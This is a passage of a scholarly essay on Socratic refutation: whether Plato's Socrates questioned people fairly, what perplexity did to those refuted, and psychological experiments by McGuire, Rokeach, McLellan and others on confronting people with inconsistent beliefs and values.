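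In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle found the mistake in the list of examples. The man who limps voluntarily is only pretending to limp, so his feet are sound. If he were voluntarily lame, he would presumably be worse than a man who could not help it, and Aristotle thought the same was true of character. A better runner is one who can run faster, and he keeps this ability when he chooses to dawdle, but whether someone is a better man also depends on what he chooses.

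Some readers think that "if there be such a man" makes the conclusion harmless, because Socrates holds elsewhere that nobody does wrong willingly, so no such man could exist. Konstantinos Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, argues that the dialogue is consistent with this doctrine and shows a just man refusing to do injustice because he does not want to. That may have been Plato's message to careful readers. But Hippias has never heard of the doctrine, and nothing he agreed to would have led him to it.

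Socrates' questions led Hippias to a conclusion that neither man believed, although Hippias seems to have meant his answers and did not give them out of shame. Both men could see that something had gone wrong because the conclusion was shocking. The argument about harm in the *Republic* has a similar flaw, but Socrates and Polemarchus both liked its conclusion, and neither went back to look for a mistake.

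### The case for the people questioned

Beversluis (2000), in *Cross-Examining Socrates*, defends the people whom Socrates refutes. When a man mentions that he is on his way to court, Socrates begins to examine him without telling him that the aim is to refute him. Beversluis compares this to strolling into a minefield. Socrates invites the answerer to disagree at every step, but the premises look like truisms, and the answerer grants them before he sees what they imply. Beversluis thinks Socrates mostly wants to win arguments, despite claiming to care for people's souls.

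Carol Poster lists some of Beversluis's examples in a 2001 review of his book. When Ion, who recites Homer for a living, says that Homer is the best poet, Socrates argues as if "best" meant "most knowledgeable". Socrates recasts Critias's definitions in forms that are easier to refute. He questions Protagoras as if whatever is not just must be unjust, though many things, such as the number seven, are neither. A reviewer in *Philosophy and Literature* (2001) likens Beversluis's Socrates to Svengali, the sinister hypnotist of Victorian fiction. If Socrates gets people to accept claims they would not otherwise accept, he is not bringing out their real beliefs.

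Some of these defences go too far. McPherran's review of *Cross-Examining Socrates* gives the treatment of Euthyphro as an example. He thinks that Socrates, unlike Euthyphro, could presumably defend his own unconventional claims under the same questioning. Poster suggests that Plato may have deliberately given Socrates weak arguments to show what can go wrong with the method. This would be a good defence of Plato, but it would confirm much of what Beversluis says about the method.

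Socrates defends himself by saying that he is also testing himself. When Critias accuses Socrates of only trying to refute him, Socrates replies that he is examining the argument mainly for his own sake, because he fears thinking he knows something when he does not. He tells Gorgias that he would be as pleased to be refuted as to refute someone else. Brown accepts much of this, and argues that Socrates can refute people and search for the truth with them at the same time. A single argument need not prove much, since Socrates learns from many conversations which opinions lead to contradictions.

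This defence gives Socrates a reason to avoid tricks, because winning by a trick would teach him nothing about his own beliefs. It helps Hippias less, because he may have only this conversation to judge by, while Socrates can compare it with hundreds of others.

Another defence is that Socrates can work only with what the answerer gives him. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, Michael Stokes argues that Socrates uses the answerer's explicit admissions, and what he knows of the man's character, commitments and way of life, to show that a person with those commitments must accept certain surprising claims or contradict himself. The answerer can also say no, as Nicias did when he refused to call fearless animals courageous. But Nicias could see that saying yes would refute his definition, and someone who cannot see where a question is leading has no particular reason to say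 no.

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (167e–168b), Socrates, speaking for Protagoras, says that it is unfair for a questioner to confuse scoring points with having a real argument. The questioner may trip his opponent as often as he can in a contest, but in a real argument he must help the other person back onto his feet and point out only the slips that are due to that person himself or to the company he has kept. Socrates adds that people questioned fairly will blame themselves for their confusion and turn to philosophy, but will come to hate it if the questioner is unfair.

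By this standard, Laches' trouble over the diver came largely from his own views, since he really did admire both skill and reckless bravery. Socrates caused most of Hippias's trouble by stretching what Hippias had granted about runners and archers to cover good and bad men.

### The square in the sand

Socrates asks Meno's slave questions that are at least as leading as those he asks Hippias. The boy has to find a square with twice the area of one measuring four square feet, and he has already guessed wrong twice.

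Socrates goes back to the boy's first square, which consists of four small squares the size of the original. He draws a diagonal across each so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square into halves of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

The boy did not think of the diagonal himself, and he could hardly have given the answer as a number, because the side is √8 feet (about 2.83), which no fraction equals exactly. Socrates had told him he could point to the line instead of calculating. Most of the boy's other answers are "yes" or a small number, and he would probably have agreed to a lot of what Socrates suggested. It is therefore hard to take literally Socrates' claim that he is only asking questions.

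But the boy does not have to trust Socrates. If Socrates had tried to persuade him that the side was three feet, the boy could have counted nine squares in the drawing and known that something was wrong. He could redraw the figure the next day, with nobody questioning him, and get the same result. Socrates says the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, but that he will come to know these things properly if someone asks him about them many times and in many ways (85c).

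It is not obvious what could play the part of the drawing in ethics. As Socrates told Euthyphro, people have nothing like measurement to settle their ethical disputes.

One candidate is a person's judgement about a particular case. Nearly everyone who hears about the man who lends his weapons and then goes mad can see that it would be wrong to return them, whoever asks the question. Hippias likewise refuses to call a deliberate wrongdoer good, and so can tell that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument. These judgements are less reliable than counting squares, however, because they can depend on a person's upbringing. Polus was just as sure that a successful tyrant is happy, and he might have thought otherwise if he had been brought up differently.

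The other candidate is Socrates' own suggestion of asking the same thing in many ways. If he had first asked Hippias about a doctor who poisons his patients on purpose, Hippias might have said that this man could be a better doctor than one who kills by mistake, but was certainly a worse man. Hippias would then have had an answer ready when Socrates moved from skills to character.

A verdict that stays the same however the questions are put could still be false, so this test cannot check a moral claim the way the drawing checks a geometrical one. It is better suited to value clarification, because there the person wants to find out what he himself values. Without the questioner, the father who might disown his son could ask himself several versions of the question, including some without the word "disown", and compare his answers with how he has treated his children when they disobeyed him.

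### The brothers who refute anyone

The brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus practise eristic in the *Euthydemus*. They ask Cleinias, a boy eager to learn, whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant. Before he answers, Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will be refuted whatever he says. Cleinias says the wise. Euthydemus replies that people who are learning something do not know it yet, so they must be ignorant. When Cleinias accepts this, Dionysodorus asks which boys learn what the teacher dictates, and the answer is the clever ones.

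The trick depends on a Greek verb that means both "learn" and "understand". Socrates explains this to Cleinias and says that a person who mastered many such tricks would know no more about how things are. He could only make fun of people, like someone who pulls away a stool as another person is about to sit down.

Socrates' refutations look rather similar to the brothers'. He too demands short answers, uses words with more than one sense and leads people to contradict themselves while an audience enjoys it. Brown mentions Benson's proposal that the brothers care only about contradictions in words, while Socrates looks for contradictions in what people believe. According to O'Connor's review of Scott's volume, Hayden Ausland found many parallels between Socrates' verbal manoeuvres and the way litigants argued in the Athenian lawcourts.

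Benson's distinction does affect how the brothers ask questions. When Socrates says he does not understand one of Euthydemus's questions, Euthydemus tells him to answer according to whatever he takes it to mean. He also gets annoyed when Socrates adds qualifications, such as that he knows things with his soul "when I know them". A questioner looking for a conflict between beliefs has to allow qualifications in order to find out what the answerer means, but they get in the way of a questioner who wants only a contradiction in words.

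Socrates's questioning differs from Euthydemus's in form as well as aim, and an observer could look for the difference in a transcript. Socrates often asks people what they mean and lets them restate their views. But he passes over Hippias's qualifications "in running" and "in the case of archery", which comes close to what Euthydemus does. Socrates's better intentions would not have helped Hippias, who could not see them.

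At the end of the *Euthydemus*, Crito reports that a listener thought Socrates should be ashamed of submitting to such people. Cayer (2026), in *Plato's Criticism of Socrates*, argues that this critic was right, because Socrates put Cleinias's soul at risk by going along with the brothers. Socrates did protect the boy to some extent by explaining the trick with "learn", but Hippias and Polemarchus had nobody to do this for them.

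### Aristotle's rules

Aristotle tried to regulate such exchanges in the eighth book of his *Topics*. He says that nobody had yet laid down rules for people who argue for practice or to test a claim, as opposed to those who compete to win, and he offers some of his own. In the exercise he has in mind, the answerer defends a thesis, and the questioner tries to derive its denial from the answers. Both players know this from the start. His rules include the following:

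- The questioner should ask things that the answerer can answer with "yes" or "no". "What is man?" does not qualify.
- The premises should be more acceptable than the conclusion, and the answerer may refuse those that are not.
- If a question is unclear, the answerer may say that he does not understand it. If it is true in one sense and false in another, he should say so. If he notices the second sense only later, he can explain that he had the first in mind.
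- If the answerer has granted many similar cases but refuses the general claim, he must give a counterexample. This should not normally be the very case in dispute.
- The answerer should not obstruct the argument merely to be difficult. The two have a common task, and anyone who gets in the way of it is a bad partner.

Aristotle also advises the answerer not to defend certain theses, including that pleasure is the good and that doing injustice is better than suffering it. He warns that people will hate the answerer for this because they will assume he means what he says. Callicles defends the first thesis, and Polus defends something close to the second.

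The third rule would have helped most of the people in this section. Polemarchus could have said that "harm" has two senses, and Polus could have said whether he meant "shameful" by nature or by convention. But the rule doesn't help an answerer who fails to notice an ambiguity, and Aristotle does not require the questioner to point it out.

The same book teaches questioners to hide what they are doing. It advises them to ask for premises out of order, add some that they do not need, and avoid seeming eager for the ones that matter. It also advises them to raise an occasional objection against themselves, because answerers are less suspicious of someone who appears to argue fairly. This is acceptable in an exercise between students who both know the rules and can swap roles the next day, but much less so when the answerer has not agreed to the exercise and the questions are about how he should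 live.

Under these rules, Hippias could have refused the general claim that a mind is better if it errs voluntarily, but he would have needed a counterexample. He could not have used the deliberate wrongdoer, since that is the case in dispute. Aristotle's remark about limping suggests a better one. A soldier who cripples his own foot to avoid a battle is lame voluntarily, and hardly anyone would think him better than a man who was born lame.

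## What perplexity did to the people refuted

At the end of the *Hippias Minor*, Hippias still rejects the conclusion but cannot find the mistake that led to it. Socrates thinks people in this sort of difficulty are better off than before. In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Meno compares Socrates to the torpedo, a fish that numbs whoever touches it. Meno says he used to make speeches about virtue to large audiences, but now his soul and tongue are numb and he cannot say what virtue is.

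### The claimed benefit

Socrates answers Meno by giving Meno's slave the same shock in the geometry lesson. When the boy's guesses have failed and he says he does not know, Socrates asks Meno whether they have harmed him (84a–c). The boy used to think he knew how to double a square, and would happily have given his wrong answer to any number of people. Socrates says the boy would never have looked for knowledge he thought he already had, but will be glad to search now that he feels the difficulty. Meno agrees with all of this.

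The scene does not show that perplexity made the boy want to learn, though he is plausibly better off without his false belief. He carries on, but he is a slave answering questions in front of his master and could hardly have walked away. Meno is free to choose, and when Socrates proposes that they look again for what virtue is, he says he would rather go back to his original question, whether virtue can be taught.

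In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea claims even more for refutation (230a–e). He says that fathers usually scold or advise their sons, with much effort and little result, because nobody who thinks himself wise wants to learn. Some people therefore question a man instead, collect his opinions and show him that they conflict. He becomes angry with himself and gentle towards others. Just as a doctor clears out whatever is blocking the body before prescribing food, the questioners have to remove the man's conceit before teaching can do him any good, and they do this by making him ashamed (Fowler's translation has "an attitude of modesty", but the Greek word means shame). According to the visitor, refutation gives the listeners the greatest pleasure and the man himself the most lasting benefit.

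Scholars disagree about whether the visitor is describing Socrates. Zaks (2018), in *Socratic Elenchus in the Sophist*, argues that he is, since Socrates also exposes false claims to knowledge by bringing a person's answers together. One objection is that many of the people Socrates refutes are not gentle afterwards. Zaks replies that Socrates himself promises this gentleness at the end of the *Theaetetus*. That is a good reason to think the visitor means Socrates, but it does not show that refutation made people gentler. Socrates says in the *Apology* that it made them angry with him instead of with themselves.

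### Seven who admitted that they did not know

By Benson's count, Socrates examined 21 people who claimed to be wise or whom others called wise. (Hippias is counted twice because he appears in two dialogues.) Socrates found none of them wise and persuaded only seven of their ignorance. The seven do not include people like Laches, who still think they know but cannot find the words.

| Who | What he admits |
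|---|---|
| Charmides | He does not know what his third definition means, or whether he is temperate |
| Crito | He cannot answer a question about escaping, because he does not understand it |
| Ion | He recites Homer by divine inspiration, not skill |
| Nicias | They have not found out what courage is |
| Hippocrates, a young man eager to study with Protagoras | He cannot say what a sophist teaches |
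| Meno | He cannot say what virtue is |
| Meno's slave | He does not know which line will double the square |

Benson rightly qualifies Nicias's case with "perhaps", since Nicias thinks he has spoken well enough and plans to correct any mistakes later with the help of another teacher. Ion is also a doubtful case. When Socrates offers him a choice between being dishonest and being divinely inspired, he says that being inspired sounds much finer.

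The famous teachers Gorgias, Protagoras, Hippias and Thrasymachus never say that they are ignorant, and neither do Euthyphro and Critias. Among those who do, Charmides, Hippocrates and the slave are young, and Crito is an old friend of Socrates. They had less of a reputation for wisdom to lose. The visitor recommends questioning as a cure for conceit, but it seems to work best on people who have little conceit.

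Admitting ignorance is only the first half of the benefit, and the second is wanting to search for what one doesn't know. Benson notes that only Meno and the slave continue the conversation after admitting ignorance, so Plato gives us little chance to see whether the others want to search.

### How the others left, and what became of them

Euthyphro says he is in a hurry and leaves. Plato does not say whether he went on with the case against his father. Thrasymachus blushes and then merely nods along. He stays for the rest of the *Republic*, and in the sixth book Socrates says that he and Thrasymachus have just become friends. But nothing suggests that Thrasymachus has changed his mind about justice.

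Callicles comes closer to changing his mind. Late in the *Gorgias* (513c), he says that Socrates somehow seems to be right, but that, like most people, he is not quite persuaded. Socrates blames Callicles' love of the Athenian people, and thinks Callicles would be persuaded if they examined the same questions often and more thoroughly.

In Plato's *Symposium* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), the politician Alcibiades arrives drunk at a party and describes how Socrates' questioning affects him (216a–c). Socrates forces him to admit that he neglects himself while he attends to the affairs of Athens. Alcibiades cannot deny that he ought to do as Socrates says, but as soon as he leaves, he gives in to his desire for popularity. When he next sees Socrates, he remembers what he admitted and is ashamed, so he runs away as if from the Sirens. He often wishes Socrates were dead, but knows he would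 be even more miserable if Socrates died.

Alcibiades' statement is the best evidence in Plato that an admission can last, because he still thinks what he admitted was true even when nobody is questioning him. He seems to understand his own values rather well, since he can say both what he thinks he should care about and what attracts him. Yet he lives as he did before, and the shame that was supposed to make him ready to learn now makes him avoid the one person who might teach him.

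Critias and Charmides did much worse. In 404 BC, after Sparta defeated Athens, a group of oligarchs called the Thirty Tyrants took control of the city. Critias was one of their leaders. Charmides led the Ten, who governed the port for them, though people often count him as one of the Thirty. The regime killed at least 1,500 Athenians, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critias (460—403 B.C.E.)*. Both men were relatives of Plato. The *Seventh Letter*, whose authorship scholars dispute, describes how their conduct put Plato off a political career.

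Charmides seems at first to be one of Socrates' successes. At the end of the dialogue named after him, he says that he needs Socrates' help and will come to him every day. He and Critias then joke about plotting and using force if Socrates refuses. Plato's first readers knew that both men had later taken part in the violent rule of the Thirty Tyrants in Athens.

In *Memorabilia*, Xenophon defends Socrates against the charge that he was responsible for Critias and Alcibiades. He says both men controlled their passions as long as they were with Socrates. Critias then went to Thessaly and fell in with lawless men. Great ladies and powerful men spoiled Alcibiades, who neglected himself like an athlete who wins too easily and stops training. Xenophon argues that nobody blames a flute teacher whose pupil gets worse under another master. He adds that the two had come to Socrates for the sake of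 politics, resented his questions about their errors, and left as soon as they thought themselves better than the politicians.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Socrates corrupted them, but it also implies that the good he did them lasted only while they were in his company. Alcibiades says much the same about himself. The visitor, by contrast, promised a lasting benefit.

### Clitophon's complaint

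The *Cleitophon* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1929), usually spelled *Clitophon*, is a short dialogue attributed to Plato that consists almost entirely of Clitophon's complaint against Socrates. Clitophon has greatly admired Socrates' speeches. In them, Socrates tells people that they put all their energy into making money but never find anyone to teach their sons how to use it justly, and that they train their bodies but neglect their souls. Clitophon thinks these speeches can wake people up.

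But what should they do once they are awake? Clitophon asks Socrates' companions whether they are supposed to spend their lives urging other people to care about virtue, so that those people can urge others. If someone told us to look after our bodies, he could go on to tell us about exercise and medicine. One companion replies that justice is the skill that looks after the soul. Clitophon then asks what justice produces, as medicine produces health and carpentry produces houses:

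- Several of them say "the beneficial", "the useful" or something similar. But every skill aims at what is useful, so this does not distinguish justice from carpentry.
- Another says that justice produces friendship in cities. Friendship is always good, he thinks, so he refuses to count the harmful attachments of children and animals. Real friendship is agreement, and agreement means shared knowledge, because shared opinions can do harm. The bystanders object that doctors also share knowledge, and can say what it is about.
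- Socrates himself says that justice helps friends and harms enemies. Later it turns out that the just man never harms anybody.

After questioning Socrates many times, Clitophon gives up. He decides that Socrates either does not know what justice is or will not say, so he plans to go to Thrasymachus, or to anyone else who can help. He concludes that Socrates is extremely valuable to people whom nobody has yet urged to care about virtue, but almost a hindrance to those who already care about it. The dialogue ends without a reply from Socrates.

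Scholars have doubted since the early nineteenth century that Plato wrote the *Clitophon*. Slings (1999), in his edition of the dialogue, argues that its target is moral preaching, which Socrates' speech parodies. On this reading, the author thinks that refutation *does* lead to insight, and shows this by having Clitophon refute the companions. Cayer thinks that Clitophon is wrong to expect an ignorant man to teach him justice, but that Socrates is partly responsible for leaving him perplexed.

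Slings may be right about the target, but the complaint also applies to refutation. Perplexity may make a person want to learn, but it does not help him choose a teacher. Clitophon has learned that several accounts of justice fail, and he cares about justice more than he used to, but he still doesn't know what to do differently. He is now looking for a teacher, and the one he has in mind believes that injustice benefits the person who commits it.

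### Losing the convictions of childhood

In the seventh book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates himself warns that refutation can do harm (537d–539d). He compares the person refuted to a boy who grows up in a rich family, surrounded by flatterers, and learns as a man that the couple who raised him are not his parents. He cannot find his real parents. While he believed he was the couple's son, he respected them more than the flatterers. Now he will probably stop caring about the couple and live as the flatterers advise, unless he has an unusually good character.

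Socrates says that we all grow up under convictions about what is just and honourable, as we do under our parents, and that we also have pleasures that tempt us the other way. When someone asks a young man what the honourable is, he gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver. The questioner refutes him again and again, until he thinks that what he called honourable is no more honourable than shameful. The same happens with the just and the good. He no longer respects his old principles and cannot find the true ones, so he does what he feels like doing.

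The young man reasons badly when he concludes, from his failure to define the honourable, that nothing is really honourable. A father would make the same mistake if he decided that he owed his son nothing because he could not say what he owed him. Some of what Socrates says elsewhere encourages the mistake, because it implies that nobody can know whether an act is honourable until he can define the honourable. If that is right, a man who has just failed to define it has no knowledge to set against his desires. He could still act on his old beliefs, but repeated refutations have weakened his trust in them, while his desires, which never depended on a definition, are as strong as ever.

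Socrates also describes boys who have just discovered argument. They treat it as a game and, like puppies, enjoy tearing at people. After refuting many people and being refuted by many others, they stop believing anything they believed before, and give philosophy a bad name. He therefore proposes that even carefully selected students wait until they are thirty to begin this kind of argument.

Charmides, Lysis, Menexenus and Cleinias were all much younger than that when Socrates questioned them. Grote and others thought that Plato had changed his mind since writing those dialogues. Shorey, the translator, denies this and points out that Socrates is usually simpler and more encouraging with the young, as in the *Lysis* and the *Euthydemus*, though he admits that the *Charmides* might be an exception. The *Apology* gives Grote some support, because Socrates says there that the sons of rich men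 copy him and refute people for fun, and he does not suggest that this might be bad for them.

### Excuses for the failures

Candiotto (2014), in *Elenchos public et honte dans la troisieme partie du Gorgias de Platon*, agrees that Plato rarely shows anyone changing for the better, and explains this by how people respond to shame. They can use it to change themselves, or hide it to protect their position in society. This describes Callicles well, and Alcibiades bears some responsibility for running away from advice he thinks is right. But the visitor in the *Sophist* recommended refutation for people who think too highly of themselves to take advice, so their resistance cannot excuse its failure to change them.

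Socrates' excuse for failing to persuade Callicles is that one conversation is not enough. Benson agrees that a single refutation may show Socrates that someone is ignorant but will seldom convince the person himself. Zaks suggests that the promised calm may come only with practice. In the *Laches* (188a–b), Nicias says that he is used to Socrates' questions, enjoys them, and thinks it does people no harm to hear what they have done badly. Nicias shows this calm, but he is a poor example of someone admitting ignorance. Repetition may be necessary for some people, but it was clearly not enough for Critias and Alcibiades, who had spent plenty of time with Socrates, or for Clitophon, who questioned him at length.

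Others say the real beneficiaries are the audience. Candiotto thinks that when an answerer hides his shame, the listeners recognise his failure anyway, and the refutation purifies them instead. Readers are even better placed than listeners, because they can stop, go back and look for the premise Hippias should have refused, and they have no reputation to defend. Cayer thinks Plato's written dialogues are safer than Socrates' conversations, though no more effective.

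Plato may well have written dialogues so that readers could benefit from the refutations, but this explanation gives up the claim that refutation helps the person refuted. Readers can also easily enjoy Euthyphro's confusion without asking whether they could define piety themselves, and those who do have not exposed any of their own beliefs to refutation.

### Conversations that an author composed

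Benson's seven out of 21 is not a success rate, because Plato decided what Socrates asked, what people answered and how they reacted. He could have written a scene in which Euthyphro dropped the case against his father. Readers can check the logic of the refutation even if the conversation never happened, but they cannot check in the same way whether it would have made a real Euthyphro thoughtful or just annoyed.

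Xenophon, another admirer of Socrates, describes a refutation that leads to instruction. A conceited young man called Euthydemus (not the teacher of argument) goes away from it despising himself and thinking he is no better than a slave. He then comes back and hardly leaves Socrates' side, and Socrates stops confusing him and tells him plainly what he needs to know. Moore (2015), in *Xenophon's Socratic Education in Memorabilia 4*, reads what follows as a five-stage course, beginning with *sôphrosynê*, the virtue that Charmides could not define. Plato's Socrates never offers his friends a course like this. Clitophon's complaint would not apply to Xenophon's Socrates, who always has something to teach next. Moore asks whether Plato and Xenophon disagreed about philosophy or simply wrote different kinds of work.

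Still, the dialogues are some evidence about real people. Plato knew Socrates and several of those who talked with him, and he wanted readers to think well of Socrates. If Plato had regularly seen refutation transform people, we would expect him to show it more often. Xenophon, who was even keener to show that Socrates did people good, admits that many of those Socrates humbled never came near him again. But Plato and Xenophon may have drawn on the same stories, and Plato may have left people perplexed so that readers would continue the inquiry themselves.

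The later careers of the historical Critias, Charmides and Alcibiades show that conversations with Socrates did not reliably make men just. They don't show that refutation made these three any worse, since ambitious young aristocrats who had never met Socrates also betrayed Athens or joined the oligarchs. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how Critias, for example, would have behaved if Socrates had left him alone, which neither Plato nor Xenophon could have known.

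## Experiments on confronting people with their own inconsistencies

Psychologists, unlike Plato, can compare the people they question with a control group that they don't question. Most participants are students, and many only fill in questionnaires, so the experiments don't reproduce the kind of conversation in the *Gorgias*. But they do test whether people change when their own answers conflict, and in which direction.

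### The Socratic effect

In 1960 the American psychologist William McGuire gave students a questionnaire that asked how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements formed arguments, but he scattered them so that the connection was hard to notice. The premises of one argument were that the city would ban any recreation that seriously endangered health and that pollution was making it dangerous to swim at the local beaches. Its conclusion was that the city would ban swimming there.

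Suppose a student gives the first statement a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.7, and thinks that neither affects the other. Then the chance that both are true is 0.56. Since the two together imply the third, he should give the ban at least 0.56, and more if he thinks the city might ban swimming for some other reason. If he gives it only 0.3, his answers conflict, and the size of such gaps measures his inconsistency.

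When the students answered again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the conflicts. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. He thought the questions had brought related beliefs to mind together, and the students had then adjusted them. He also found that students tended to rate a statement as more likely if they wanted it to be true, which may explain some of the conflicts.

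Another psychologist, Robert Wyer, used a more exact measure. It requires people to say how likely the conclusion is if a given premise is true, and how likely it is if the premise is false:

P(ban) = P(polluted) × P(ban if polluted) + P(not polluted) × P(ban if not polluted)

Someone who answers 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 to the questions about pollution should put the chance of a ban at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she says 0.4, her answers are inconsistent by 0.22. In 1972, Rosen and Wyer used this kind of measure and found the Socratic effect again.

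The effect is only loosely "Socratic", since it involves no refutation and no perplexity. A smaller gap also does not mean that the beliefs have become more accurate. The student can close it by expecting a ban or by deciding that the beaches are clean, just as Charmides could have given up any of his three statements.

The order of the questions also matters. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, asked 500 American adults sets of three questions such as these:

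1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

When the questions came in this order, 20.5 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers. When the order was reversed, which brought the relevant facts to mind before the question about whales, 8 per cent did. Socrates normally uses the first order, because he asks for a thesis and then for the premises. If he had begun by asking Laches about soldiers who fight while retreating, Laches might never have defined courage as staying at one's post.

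Sommer and Lombrozo then showed people their three answers together and offered them the chance to change any of them. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to accept, and they usually changed an answer that was causing the conflict. But in a second experiment, 56 per cent of the people who had answered such questions inconsistently attributed the inconsistency to how they had understood a question, and only 42 per cent attributed it to their answers. Some of them may have been saving face. But if people can plausibly explain conflicting answers about whales this way, a questioner should be slow to conclude that someone who gives conflicting answers about "harm" or "courage" has conflicting values.

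People do not always resolve a conflict between their beliefs without help. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev studied 575 people whose answers during a training session conflicted with those they had given beforehand, and they did not spontaneously revise their beliefs. People may be more likely to do so when they see their answers side by side, as in the whale experiment.

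### Telling students what their values imply

In the late 1960s Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, tried to do something similar with values. Other psychologists usually created a conflict, either by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Rokeach instead wanted to make people aware of conflicts that they had long had without noticing, much as Socrates claims to do with Polus. Psychologists call his procedure value self-confrontation. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes its main version, which went roughly as follows:

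1. Each student ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, happiness and salvation, in order of importance. He then guessed how students at the university ranked them on average.
2. The experimenter showed him the real averages. Freedom came first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. The student said whether he sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether he had taken part in it.
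4. The experimenter showed him how students with different views on civil rights had ranked the two values. Activists put freedom sixth and equality fifth, while opponents put freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that the opponents wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to everyone else's.
5. The student compared his own ranking with these figures, and said which of his rankings he was dissatisfied with.

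A control group ranked the values and heard nothing about them. In the largest study, the experimenters asked both groups to rank the values again on later occasions. The table gives the average number of places by which each value rose:

| | After 3 weeks | After 3–5 months | After 15–17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, confronted students | 1.91 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| Equality, control group | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
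| Freedom, confronted students | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| Freedom, control group | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The confronted students' attitudes to civil rights had not improved after three weeks, but had improved by the two later measurements. The experimenters also watched for relevant behaviour outside the laboratory for up to 21 months. According to McLellan, the confronted students were more likely than the control group to do things such as join the NAACP, the main American civil rights organisation.

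It is remarkable that after a single session, some of these students acted differently months later, when nobody was questioning them. Alcibiades agreed with Socrates but went on living as before.

It is less clear that the students had discovered an inconsistency. Ranking freedom first and equality eleventh is not contradictory, since a student might want freedom for everybody and have taken "equality" to mean equal incomes. The experimenter supplied the premise that a low ranking of equality shows indifference to other people's freedom and, unlike Socrates with Charmides, drew the conclusion without requiring anyone to agree to the premise first.

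Rokeach thought the important conflict was between a person's view of himself and how he sees himself performing in a given situation, not between two values or between a value and an attitude. On this account, a student who considers himself fair-minded learns that he ranks values as opponents of civil rights do, becomes dissatisfied with himself, and ranks equality higher. If Rokeach was right, the procedure resembles the refutation of Callicles, who gave up hedonism when he saw that it put him on the side of cowards.

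### Which part of the procedure changed them

McLellan took the procedure apart. He tested 300 students on their values, gave them one of five treatments three weeks later, and tested them again after another four weeks. One group went through the full procedure and a control group did a neutral task. Each of the other three groups missed one ingredient:

- One group saw its own rankings and other students' rankings, but had to work out for itself what they meant.
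- Another heard the experimenter's interpretation of its own rankings, but did not see how other students had ranked the values.
- A third saw the other students' rankings and heard the interpretation, but did not rank its own values during the session.

The first two of these groups showed no significant change in either value. The third group's treatment had worked in an earlier experiment by Rokeach and McLellan. In that experiment, students who skipped their own rankings changed as much as those who did not.

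The students who had all the figures but no one to interpret them did not change, and students could change without stating their own values in the session at all. Both results count against the view that people change because they see a conflict in their own answers. McLellan had predicted this, arguing that people already know roughly where they stand, need other people's rankings to be confident of what words like "equality" mean, and avoid an unpleasant conclusion unless somebody states it for them.

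That may be right, but a less flattering explanation fits the results equally well. The students learned which kind of person ranks equality low, and an authority told them that such people are selfish. They may have moved equality up to avoid being like them, without examining what they valued. Imitation alone cannot explain that change, since the average student ranked equality only eleventh. But it might explain why the students also raised freedom, even though the experimenter had implied that they cared too much about their own. The figures they saw put freedom first, while a typical student ranked it about fifth.

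In the spring of 1970 a graduate student at Michigan State tested whether the argument would work with a different subject. He told one group that people who rank happiness high and equality low tend to oppose civil rights, and that they seem indifferent to other people's happiness. Six weeks later, this group had moved equality up their rankings by an average of 2.29 places, compared with 0.48 in the control group. He gave another group the same argument with labour unions in place of civil rights, using real figures that showed a similar pattern. They raised equality by only 0.62 places, not significantly more than the control group.

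The two arguments have the same form, so the form cannot explain the difference. He suspected that the charge of selfishness explained it. A student in Michigan in 1970 could probably shrug off being told that he had something in common with opponents of labour unions, but he would have been much more uncomfortable to find himself among opponents of civil rights.

An ordinary speech can also lead people to rank a value higher. In an experiment that McLellan reviews, Hollen gave students part of a speech in which a well-known social psychologist said that people should care more about "a world of beauty". The students ranked it higher immediately afterwards, and those retested a month later still did. McLellan suggests that the speech worked by confronting students with their idea of themselves as friends of nature. Perhaps it did, but if every successful speech counts as self-confrontation,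 we can no longer use the theory to distinguish confronting people from persuading them.

### Values that did not move

Rokeach and his colleagues held that people change their values only in a direction that suits their view of themselves. McLellan illustrates this with Waddell's failed attempt to make black students at a southern university more militant. Waddell told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first seemed to care more about peace than about the oppression of black people, hoping they would rank peace lower and a value he called "black value system" higher. The students differed from a control group immediately afterwards, but the difference disappeared within three weeks, and their attitudes never changed. McLellan suggests that the students did not think of themselves as opposed to peace, so Waddell had not shown them anything they needed to correct.

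This explanation is plausible but too easy. As McLellan admits, researchers had not yet found a way to measure how people saw themselves, and assumed that most students thought of themselves as egalitarian. Without such a measure, one can explain any success by saying the new value suited the students' view of themselves, and any failure by saying it did not.

In *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, Grube (1976) tried to test the idea directly. All the students in the experiment ranked equality between thirteenth and eighteenth. Grube divided them by whether this low ranking probably clashed with their view of themselves, then put both groups through a confrontation designed to make them rank equality higher. Five weeks later, only the students with a probable clash had raised its ranking.

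So people who were comfortable with a low opinion of equality could hear the accusation without changing their opinion, much as Thrasymachus kept his opinion of justice. But the experiment tested only half of the claim, because Grube pressed everyone to value equality more. To show that values move in only one direction, one would also have to press people who see themselves as egalitarian to care less about equality, and find that they did not.

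### How long the changes last

Few later experimenters waited more than a year to see whether people had changed. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019 that tried to change people's values in various ways, and concluded that it is possible. However, only two measured values again after a substantial delay, one after four weeks and the other after three months. Seven did not measure them beforehand.

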